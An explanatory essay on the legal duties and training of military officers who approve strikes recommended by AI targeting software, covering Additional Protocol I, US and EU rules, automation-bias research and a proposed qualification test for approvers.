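Officers who approve a strike have legal duties to the people near the target, even if they have never seen the test report for the software. Most of these duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that its forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. The Protocol does not set a probability at which an attack becomes lawful.

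### The duties that apply to an uncertain target

The approver may direct an attack only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, or objects that contribute effectively to military action. An enemy missile launcher qualifies, but a farm lorry doesn't unless it is carrying missiles. Even a correct label of "lorry" is therefore not enough to show whether the lorry may be attacked.

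Article 57 of the Protocol requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague called the duty "high but not absolute". The committee said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets, but could use some discretion in choosing those means.

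The ICRC applies this duty to decision support systems. The law calls for assessing information from all available sources, so an approver who relies on one system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target is unlikely to have done enough. If a drone is overhead and the suspected launcher isn't about to fire, a second look is feasible, and the approver should normally order one.

Under Article 50, a person is presumed to be a civilian if doubt remains about their status. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether they are being used for military action. Neither article quite fits the vehicle under the net, because the doubt is about what the vehicle is rather than how it is being used. But the people inside may be civilians, and Article 50 protects them, so the practical result is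 probably the same.

Both presumptions apply only when someone has a doubt. Article 52 mentions schools by name, yet it did not protect the school in Minab, because the database listed a military facility and the staff apparently saw no reason to question it. A confident label from a classifier can also keep an approver from doubting a target. The duty to verify is the more important safeguard because it applies whether or not the approver feels unsure.

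The approver must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose software estimates a 10 percent chance that five people are in the house next door, a 30 percent chance that two are, and a 60 percent chance that it is empty. If the blast would kill everyone inside, the expected toll is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.1 deaths. That average helps the approver compare weapons or times of day, but it does not show the 10 percent chance of killing five people. Software can calculate the average, but the ICRC insists that a person has to decide whether the harm is excessive.

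### Whether doubt can be a number

If any doubt triggered the presumption, almost every attack would be unlawful, because nobody is completely certain. The law has to allow some doubt, and a probability seems to be a way to state how much.

A number would make approvals more consistent than a word such as "likely", which officers interpret differently. If approvers wrote down a figure, investigators could also check how often targets with that figure turned out to be lawful.

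Wrong strikes don't go away when commanders refuse to state a threshold, and they become harder to count. This is a reply to the objection that a threshold of 90 percent would officially permit up to 100 wrong strikes in every 1,000.

A better objection is that the score on the screen usually isn't the probability that the target is lawful. A score of 0.87 for "launcher" may be badly calibrated or based on the wrong base rate. It also doesn't account for who is in the vehicle or whether its army has abandoned it. An approver who compared the score with a legal threshold of 0.85 would be treating the vehicle's resemblance to a launcher as if it settled whether the attack was lawful.

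A single threshold would also not reflect the stakes. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue that the certainty an attacker needs should vary with the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. Like the formula that weighs the harm of a wrong strike against the benefit of a right one, this approach could let an approver justify acting on a flag that is right only 27 percent of the time if the target were valuable enough, which is the kind of gamble the presumption is meant to prevent.

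In 2011, the international judges trying the Croatian general Ante Gotovina treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. Appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard a year later because the trial judges had not shown how the evidence supported it, and Gotovina went free. The case concerned the accuracy of artillery, but a threshold for doubt would also need evidence to support it, which nobody has yet.

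A number is therefore more useful for showing doubt than for ruling it out. If local records show that 27 percent of flags are right, a flag alone leaves serious doubt on any reading of the rule. If they show 97 percent, the approver still has to consider what the records leave out, such as decoys or a change in who uses the road.

### States that read the presumption narrowly

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. France made a similar point about troop safety in 2001.

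The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, contained such a presumption. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brought the American position closer to the Protocol, but "indicates" leaves open how strong the information must be, so an approver could argue that any score above 0.5 indicates a launcher.

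Supporters of a narrow reading argue that fighters who hide among civilians create doubt on purpose, and that a soldier who has to resolve all of it may be killed first. This is a good argument when a car is speeding towards a sentry, but a much weaker one when a headquarters is working through a list of fixed sites, where another day's checking usually puts nobody in danger. Even the British reading would probably have protected the three men whom a soldier's tablet rated 59 percent likely to be hostile, because a 41 percent chance that they were not is substantial in any ordinary sense.

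### The reasonable commander

Courts and investigators judge an approver by what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position with the information available at the time. In 1948, for example, an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him.

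Later judges have required more than honesty. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Under this test, a sincere mistake is no defence if a little effort would have corrected it.

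Suppose a commander sees the software's label "launcher, 0.87" and approves a strike that kills two farmers in a lorry. She did not know that only 27 percent of the software's flags on those roads are right. A reasonable commander need not be able to calculate that figure, but most officers who receive an informant's tip would ask how often the informant had been right before, and the same question applies to software. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends mainly on what she could have found out. No international court appears to have decided such a case, so the judgments in the table are predictions.

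| What she knew or could have found out | Likely judgment |
|---|---|
| Testers had told her that 95 percent of flags were right, and she had no reason to think local conditions differed | Her ignorance probably excuses her, and the fault lies with whoever passed on the figure |
| The error rate was in a report she could have requested, and she had an hour | Her ignorance is a fault, because asking was feasible |
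| She knew that nobody had measured the error rate | She could use the flag as a lead, but needed other evidence before striking |
| The supposed launcher seemed about to fire at her troops | The law expects less checking, but investigators may ask why the force relied on untested software |
| Earlier flags from the same software had led to strikes on lorries | Her ignorance is a fault, and carrying on may be reckless |

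Investigators have already dealt with the first two kinds of ignorance in cases without AI. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing recommended against assigning criminal responsibility for the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Others had given the aircrew the wrong target, and another agency had given senior leaders wrong information. Each person's ignorance was arguably reasonable, although the organisation had failed.

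American investigators were stricter about the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, where a US gunship killed 42 people in October 2015. The crew had taken off without a list of protected sites and thought they were attacking a building held by the Taliban. Their headquarters had the coordinates of the crew's target and a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. US Central Command concluded in 2016 that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict. It did not call the attack a war crime, because the personnel had not meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, and none faced criminal charges.

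Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, war crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them. In cases of attacks on civilians, the Yugoslav tribunal also accepted recklessness, but not simple negligence. A commander who never asked about a targeting system's error rate would therefore probably escape conviction, but one who knew that most of its flags were wrong and struck anyway might be convicted. In either case, the commander's state would be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions.

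Prosecutors can also charge superiors who should have known about their subordinates' crimes. This rule is hard to apply to software, which can make mistakes but can't commit a crime.

The reasonable-commander test is partly circular. If most commanders know nothing about base rates, a court may decide that a reasonable commander doesn't either, and their shared ignorance would excuse them all. The best answer is that armed forces also have duties. The ICRC argues that they must enable users to understand and challenge a system's output, and give them enough time to do so. Once a force teaches its approvers to ask for the error rate, an approver who doesn't ask will find it harder to plead ignorance.

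### What each instrument requires

Most of the newer rules on military AI cover preparation for an attack. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026 and includes the European Union's AI Act as a civilian comparison.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | On understanding and training | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Protocol I | States that joined the Protocol | Nothing explicit | In force |
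| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Certified training for operators, and training for commanders | Update ordered in June |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Nobody, legally | Training for users and approvers | Voluntary since 2023 |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Human judgment and control | Two more years of talks |
| EU AI Act | Civilian suppliers and users | Competent, trained overseers | Main duties postponed |

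### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention the person who approves an attack, but a reviewer can hardly judge a target detector without considering who will use it and how. It could be lawful to use the detector to find vehicles worth examining but unlawful to fire at them based on its output alone. A useful review would set conditions for the detector's use, and someone would then have to tell the commander about them.

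It is unclear whether Article 36 covers decision support systems, which are not weapons themselves. A state could reasonably treat software that proposes targets as part of a method of warfare, and cautious states would review it. The Protocol has no body to check the reviews, and states rarely publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell how thorough they are. In his Lieber Institute article, Zamani would still rely on strict and regular reviews to secure human control, because the operator gets involved late in the process and can't change how a system works.

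The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, and now allows very little time to review some of them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down drones. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the required information. An official who rejects a request to use one has to sign an explanation, which may make refusing more work than agreeing. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using the weapons, and a delivery counts as a success only if operators have the training to use them lawfully and safely. Ten days may be enough to review a familiar jammer, but it would be very little time for software whose errors depend on where troops use it.

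### Directive 3000.09 and American policy in 2026

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The services don't have to certify commanders' training, but the heads of the combatant commands, such as Central Command, must use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. A commander can't do that without knowing the conditions in which the weapon was tested. However, the directive doesn't expressly require any official to send commanders the error rates.

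The directive's central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2023 version nor its predecessor makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. American diplomats were already defending this vagueness in 2016, according to Just Security. The variety of situations is a fair reason not to write one rule for both missile defence and planned strikes, but the Pentagon could write a separate rule for each so that approvers would know what to check before signing.

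American allies use different phrases, which also don't specify what officers need to know about the software before approving a target. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. Officers in a coalition could therefore approve targets from the same list under different American, British and NATO standards.

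In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, though it could have issued one without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The White House also wants the directive reviewed every year, which makes sense because the technology changes so fast.

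The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system could count as controllable even if nobody approves its actions beforehand. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable at every level, but that passage concerns Americans' civil liberties, such as privacy and free speech, rather than civilians in a war. It also requires a curriculum to teach relevant staff the capabilities and limits of current AI.

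The revised targeting doctrine goes further towards autonomy. According to NDTV, its drafters think the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that use AI, but do not supply them. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't see what the military told its commanders to check, which makes it hard for them to apply the reasonable-commander test.

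The Pentagon's AI principles are more demanding, and one requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. But the official who led the Government Accountability Office's October review told KJZZ that the 2021 memo setting out six tenets of responsible AI is not a department instruction. Four of the ten project officials in the survey said their projects' requirements did not align with those tenets. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

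Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a command for unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly. The command will need people who understand these systems, and Congress still has to authorise it. If the directive's present wording stays the same, the new commander will have the same duty as other commanders to use each weapon only in ways its testing supports.

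### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The most direct statement about approvers is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Under it, people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", make judgments that suit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. But it is voluntary, and nobody inspects the training. The June memorandum, which replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security, does not mention the declaration.

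The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the government experts agreed that states should, where necessary, give operators appropriate training and instructions. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General listed sufficient information about a weapon's capabilities and the place of use among the things people should keep. In September 2026 the experts dropped the requirement for explainable weapons, which might have helped an approver find out why a weapon would treat a vehicle as a target.

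In November 2026, a review conference agreed to two more years of work instead of turning the experts' September text into a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts can recommend whether the result of this further work should be binding.

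Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states voted for a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. But a treaty that the main military powers did not join would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons. Even a strong treaty might not cover an officer who approves targets from a decision support system, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. For that officer, the existing duties to verify targets and to presume civilian status will remain the main legal limits.

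### Competent oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules on human oversight, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The supplier must design the system so that these people can "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

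The Act also requires suppliers to state in the instructions how accurate a high-risk system is and which measures of accuracy they used. When software identifies a person at a distance by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate. Directive 3000.09 gives an officer approving a military strike no equivalent right to see an accuracy figure or get a second opinion.

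These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others. So nobody knows how well they will work. The Act doesn't set an exam or a minimum score that would prove an overseer competent. The accuracy figure will come from the supplier's own tests, so a hospital or an employer will still have to find out how often the software is right about its own patients or applicants.

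## Training and qualifying the people who approve

Laws and directives on military AI call for trained people, but none sets a pass-or-fail test for commanders. To write such a test, an armed force would have to break competence into abilities an examiner can observe. When a target is uncertain, the person approving it has to know where the system fails, interpret its numbers, recognise their own errors, find evidence that didn't come from the software, and have the standing to refuse.

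### Who needs which abilities

The operator, the commander who approves an attack and the official who approves fielding need these abilities in different forms.

| Ability | Operator | Commander | Fielding official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the limits | What the software looks like when it starts to fail | Whether today's conditions match the tests | What the tests left out |
| Interpreting numbers | What a score refers to, and which version produced it | How often such flags are right here | How high the error rate could be after a clean test |
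| Recognising one's own errors | How often they accept wrong labels | How often they approve wrong targets, and how sure they were | How often systems they approved failed later |
| Finding independent evidence | Which sensor each report came from | A source that doesn't repeat the software | Results from testers who don't need the system to pass |
| Standing to refuse | Can report a doubt without penalty | Can delay or reject a strike under pressure | Can hold back a system despite its schedule |

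A written examination can cover much of the first two rows. An examiner could ask a commander why a detector that was reliable on a test range might be wrong most of the time on a village road. To test how the commander searches for evidence, the examiner could provide three reports and see whether the commander notices that two of them copy the software's label.

Approvers can't report errors they never noticed, so they need a record of their decisions and how each turned out, or practice on targets with known answers. Their standing to refuse a strike depends partly on the organisation. A captain may know that the target's record is seven years old and still approve the strike because a general is waiting. An exercise with an impatient senior officer can test whether she gives way, but the force should also check how often its staff have refused real targets, who overruled them, and whether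 refusing harmed their careers.

Senior officers need this training and qualification too. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025) describes a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer, and warns against giving the same tool to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what the summary missed. People should therefore be qualified for a particular role as well as a particular system.

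### Examinations for operators

CSET proposes that operators of decision support systems begin with study and experiments in which mistakes are harmless, then combine classroom teaching with practical experience. The full report says operators whose systems contribute to lethal decisions "could" also take rigorous examinations tailored to the system, while CSET's summary says they "should". The unit commander would then award an official qualification that matches the operator's role.

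CSET also recommends that leaders certify whole units and repeat the assessment often, or even continuously, because the surroundings keep changing. Units would log how they used the software and how well it worked, then share the results with data scientists and testers. A commander could withdraw permission to use the software when conditions changed.

The main gap in this proposal is that nobody examines the commander, who may be the one approving strikes. A commander who has never trained on the system would also struggle to judge whether an operator is fit to use it. An outside examiner should mark the test, even if the commander signs the certificate.

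American forces already certify people for narrower jobs in targeting, such as measuring coordinates for precision weapons and estimating collateral damage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, had awarded 25,000 professional certifications by March 2025 (NGA, 2025), so examining thousands of people is feasible. Tests on coordinates are easier to grade than tests on whether a lorry is a target, though, because the examiner can look up the right answer.

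### Specialists who translate

In War on the Rocks, Eichler and Thompson propose "application translators", officers or non-commissioned officers who know computer science and statistics and serve with ordinary units. They compare these translators to the maintainers whom a pilot can ask about an aircraft. Software users often have no one similar to ask, because contractors build and maintain most military software. In their experience, users may get a highly technical guide but little instruction in how the software works.

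A translator would fix faults, explain each application and the probability behind it, and pass users' complaints to developers. Eichler and Thompson also want translators to work like the performance coaches at hedge funds, who meet managers during winning and losing streaks to look for biases. They recommend basic classes in statistics and psychology for everyone else. They don't want AI to be reserved for an elite, as nuclear propulsion is in the navy.

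The best part of this idea is that the translator would review runs of approvals with no known mistakes. A staff that has approved fifty targets in such a run has little reason to examine its habits, and a translator could find out how many of the fifty anyone had checked. But a translator can't be with every approver at all hours. A unit might also rely on the translator alone to question the software, even though that person may be its keenest supporter. The translator would need the standing to tell a commander that the software is unfit for the day's task.

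CSET's Responsible AI officer would do a related job, modelled on a unit's safety officer. The officer would spread knowledge about AI, report incidents and help maintain a central record of them. Britain's nearest equivalents are the Responsible AI Senior Officers behind the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Their title suggests they are senior, so they are unlikely to be at hand when a captain doubts what a screen shows.

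### What armed forces taught in 2025 and 2026

The US Army has published some details of its training on Maven. In March 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) described an eight-hour practical course that instructors at Fort Leavenworth were developing for operators. They had just spent a week training the trainers. The army's staff college planned to add Maven to its core course for mid-career officers, and a school that prepares officers for command was also going to teach it.

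A longer course teaches soldiers to build their own tools in Maven. Instructors from 11 army training centres took part in the course's first pilot in May (Stenson, 2026, *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*). In June, twelve soldiers from a support unit took both the operator and builder courses in less than a week before deploying (DVIDS, *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*). For comparison, the table includes a course on flying small drones (Bedwell, 2026, *Drones up*).

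| Course | Length | Main content | Assessment, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven operator | 8 hours | Using Maven in operations | None mentioned |
| Maven builder | 5 days | Bringing in data and building applications | A final project |
| Small drone operator | 10 days | Operating small drones | None mentioned |

A day may be long enough to learn to manage a map, so the length of a course is a poor measure of its quality. The content matters more, and the army doesn't mention wrong labels, base rates or automation bias in its descriptions of the Maven courses. It plans an advanced course whose graduates will get a skill identifier, a code in their records showing that they can build a tool in Maven. It has announced no similar code for the ability to recognize when Maven is wrong.

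The geospatial agency's teaching is closer to what an approver needs. In 2024 it held pilot classes in responsible AI, with separate versions for developers and users. Anna Rubinstein, who led the work, said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* that people need to understand where AI will fail so they know where to look for problems. The agency says everyone taking the certification will sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly, but a pledge can't show whether someone would notice such a failure.

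Instructors at the army's staff college ran a wargame with AI in November 2025. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, quotes an article about the wargame that recommends teaching every field officer to design AI agents, write good prompts, and quickly check and override AI results. Approvers mainly need to be able to check and override results quickly, which includes spotting invented facts. The article also proposes making AI wargames the default in the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year.

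The army has not published how many people it has trained on Maven, what score they need, or whether they must requalify when a model changes. No armed force appears to have published how its approvers perform when some recommendations are wrong. Israel doesn't seem to have disclosed what it teaches officers who approve targets from systems such as Lavender. Classified courses may cover all this, but outsiders can't assume that they do. The American requirement to certify operators' training covers only weapons, so it may not apply to Maven's users.

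### Cost, speed and constant updates

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring a qualification. If 1,000 approvers each took a 40-hour course, including a test, and two 8-hour refreshers in the first year, the training would take 56,000 hours. At $100 an hour for pay and teaching, that is $5.6 million, less than the price of six Tomahawks by Cummings's estimate. Collecting targets with known answers would add to the total, but testers need those anyway to check the software. Poor training can also be expensive. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) includes it among the common reasons that AI projects fail.

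The pace of adoption is a more serious problem. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves trainers less than a month to learn how each one fails. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the department already has too few operators who can catch a model's fabrications when its output is fluent. They would speed up the security approvals that let software onto a network, but keep a separate, independent test of whether it works. They want testers to repeat that test for each version and to measure how carefully operators examine its output at combat speed. A qualification test could supply that measurement.

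A force at war can't easily spare its approvers for a week, so it has to qualify more people than it needs in peacetime. The number of users is also growing. According to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page, the Marine Corps expanded access to Maven accounts from 1 October 2026.

Approvers could not requalify after every software update. Janes reports that NATO's version of Maven gained more than 50 applications during 2025, or about one a week. Most of these may have nothing to do with identifying targets, and an approver doesn't need to requalify because a supply chart has improved. A new image classifier matters more, because it can make mistakes the old one didn't. Trainers could run both versions on 1,000 archived images. If the labels differed on 30, those 30 would make a short lesson on what has changed, though the lesson would miss any mistakes both versions make.

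### How pilots and doctors requalify

American pilots must pass a practical test to earn a type rating for each type of large aircraft or jet they command. Airline captains return for a check or simulator training about every six months. Regulators grade the differences between variants of an aircraft to decide how much training pilots need before switching. This training can range from some reading for a small change to time in a full simulator for a large one.

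This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the nose down but left it out of the pilots' manuals. Pilots of the previous 737 could move to the new one after a short computer-based course. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the US regulator then required simulator training before the aircraft returned to service. Suppliers benefit from describing a change as minor, so someone other than the supplier should decide how much retraining approvers need for a new targeting model.

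Doctors who read mammograms have a job similar to an approver's. In the United States, they must read 240 examinations under supervision before they qualify, and then average 960 every two years. They also need at least eight hours of training for each new type of imaging. Clinics must follow up positive readings and compare them with biopsy results. In Britain, people who read breast scans for the national screening programme regularly test themselves on sets of difficult cases with known outcomes.

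Armed forces could copy doctors' use of practice cases with known answers, a minimum amount of practice, and extra training for new equipment. It is harder to copy the way biopsies confirm a diagnosis, because a strike may destroy the evidence of what the target was. Approvers therefore depend more on practice cases than doctors do, and units should find out what real targets were whenever they can.

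### Whether training works

The comparison of cadets and civilians at West Point can't show whether training made the difference. Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned military approvers to training and then gave them wrong recommendations, so the best evidence comes from other work.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues tested people alone and in two-person crews on simulated flight tasks. Lessons about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events that the automation failed to report. Crews were no better than individuals at avoiding either error, so requiring a second signature on a target may add little unless the second person looks at different evidence.

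Practice with a faulty machine makes people more careful. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with software that diagnosed faults. Those whose training included rare wrong diagnoses later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong decisions such training would prevent.

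How often errors appear in practice sessions also matters. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Wrong recommendations from good software are also rare, so a ten-minute drill with many of them at the start of a shift might help an approver catch them.

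People who know about AI's faults can still be misled by it. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received language-model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnoses scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

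Feedback can improve calibration quickly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, each followed by detailed feedback. People improved considerably, almost entirely after the first session. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. In the Good Judgment Project, less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts roughly 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. These results suggest that Friedman's two-minute lesson was a reasonable start, but that approvers should practise on targets instead of general knowledge.

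Simulator studies suggest that practice should be varied. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as stalls. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented as it had been in training, but worse and much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had trained on varied and unpredictable problems coped better with a new one than pilots who had trained on predictable ones. Patriot crews had trained on predictable problems. An approver who practises only on farm lorries mislabelled as launchers may learn to doubt lorries but still accept an outdated record of a naval base.

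### Losing skill by relying on a machine

Skills gained in training can also fade if the software does most of the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The centres began using AI in some examinations in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

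| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. That is a large fall in three months for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to three months with or without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. AI also usually raises detection in randomised trials, yet the last row of the table shows a lower rate with AI than the doctors had achieved without it a few months before, perhaps because the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study is a good reason to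 monitor unaided skill, but it is weak evidence of how fast that skill declines.

Automation may erode mental skills more than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Almost everything approvers do is a mental task of this kind.

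In 2026 some military writers also worried that relying on AI could weaken officers' judgment. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), an essay by Emelia Probasco in Foreign Affairs, considers how the growing use of AI could affect human judgment in the armed forces. Ringquist and Thompson use Aristotle's idea of weakness of will to explain why an officer who knows that a decision deserves thought may still take the machine's quick and technically sound answer. They want military schools that train officers with AI to also teach them not to rely on it too much. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. If the effect is the same for officers, they may not notice that their judgment is getting worse.

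These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured a decline in officers' judgment. An armed force could check for one by testing the same people without the software every six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 the 18th Airborne Corps's analysts identified 84 percent of objects correctly and Maven 60 percent. That is the latest comparison the corps has published, and it suggests human skill was still worth protecting. Maven may have overtaken the analysts since, but they would still need enough skill to recognise its mistakes and to keep working if an enemy jammed it. To maintain that skill, a unit could schedule some shifts without the software, as airline pilots sometimes land by hand in clear weather. It would process fewer targets on those shifts, so quiet periods are the best time for them.

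### A sample qualification test

A test for commanders could consist of 200 flagged targets, 140 valid and 60 invalid. The correct answers would come from test ranges and from old cases later confirmed on the ground. Each file would contain an image, the software's score and the usual records. Candidates would have to request any other evidence, and each request would take time. Some files would contain out-of-date records, several reports based on one image, or vehicles in terrain that was not in the software's training data.

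The candidate would approve or refuse each target and state a probability that it is valid. In this made-up example, a wrong approval carries nine times the penalty of a wrong refusal.

| Officer | Wrong approvals, of 60 | Wrong refusals, of 140 | Approvals that were right | Average probability stated for approvals | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 21 | 95% | 93% | 75 |
| B | 54 | 3 | 72% | 96% | 489 |
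| C | 3 | 98 | 93% | 80% | 125 |

Officer A is good at telling valid targets from invalid ones and is well calibrated. B approves nearly everything and is far too confident. C makes the fewest wrong approvals but refuses most of the valid targets and is underconfident. Someone who refused all 200 would have a penalty of 140, so C does only slightly better than an officer who approves nothing, and B does much worse. Examiners should also set a separate limit for each kind of error, because the factor of nine is a judgment that another force might not share.

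They should also work out the penalty for a simple rule, such as approving every target with a score above 0.9. If A can't beat the best such rule, the review adds nothing on cases like these, though it might still be useful for cases the test left out.

The result for one officer is imprecise. Six wrong approvals out of 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 20 percent, so a single test can distinguish A from B but not from a slightly worse officer. Repeating the test every year with new cases would narrow the range and stop officers from passing on the answers.

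Pace matters as much as difficulty. Candidates could review half the files at 3 minutes each and half at 15, which would take 30 hours in all. If an officer's wrong approvals rose from 10 percent at the slower pace to 60 percent at the faster one, her commander would know not to give her 20 targets an hour. On a few files, a senior officer could telephone and demand an answer.

A candidate who knows that nearly a third of the files are wrong will be more suspicious than an approver on a normal night. Airports deal with this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener afterwards. Armed forces should never do this on a live targeting network, because a fake target might reach an armed crew. They could do it during exercises, or on a copy of the software not connected to any weapon.

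The test for operators would need to include some images in which the software had flagged nothing, to check whether they notice what it missed. The official who approves fielding would need a different test, in which the examiner could supply a report of 3,000 trials without an error and ask what else the official wants to know. A good candidate would ask how many flights the images came from and how many earlier versions had failed.

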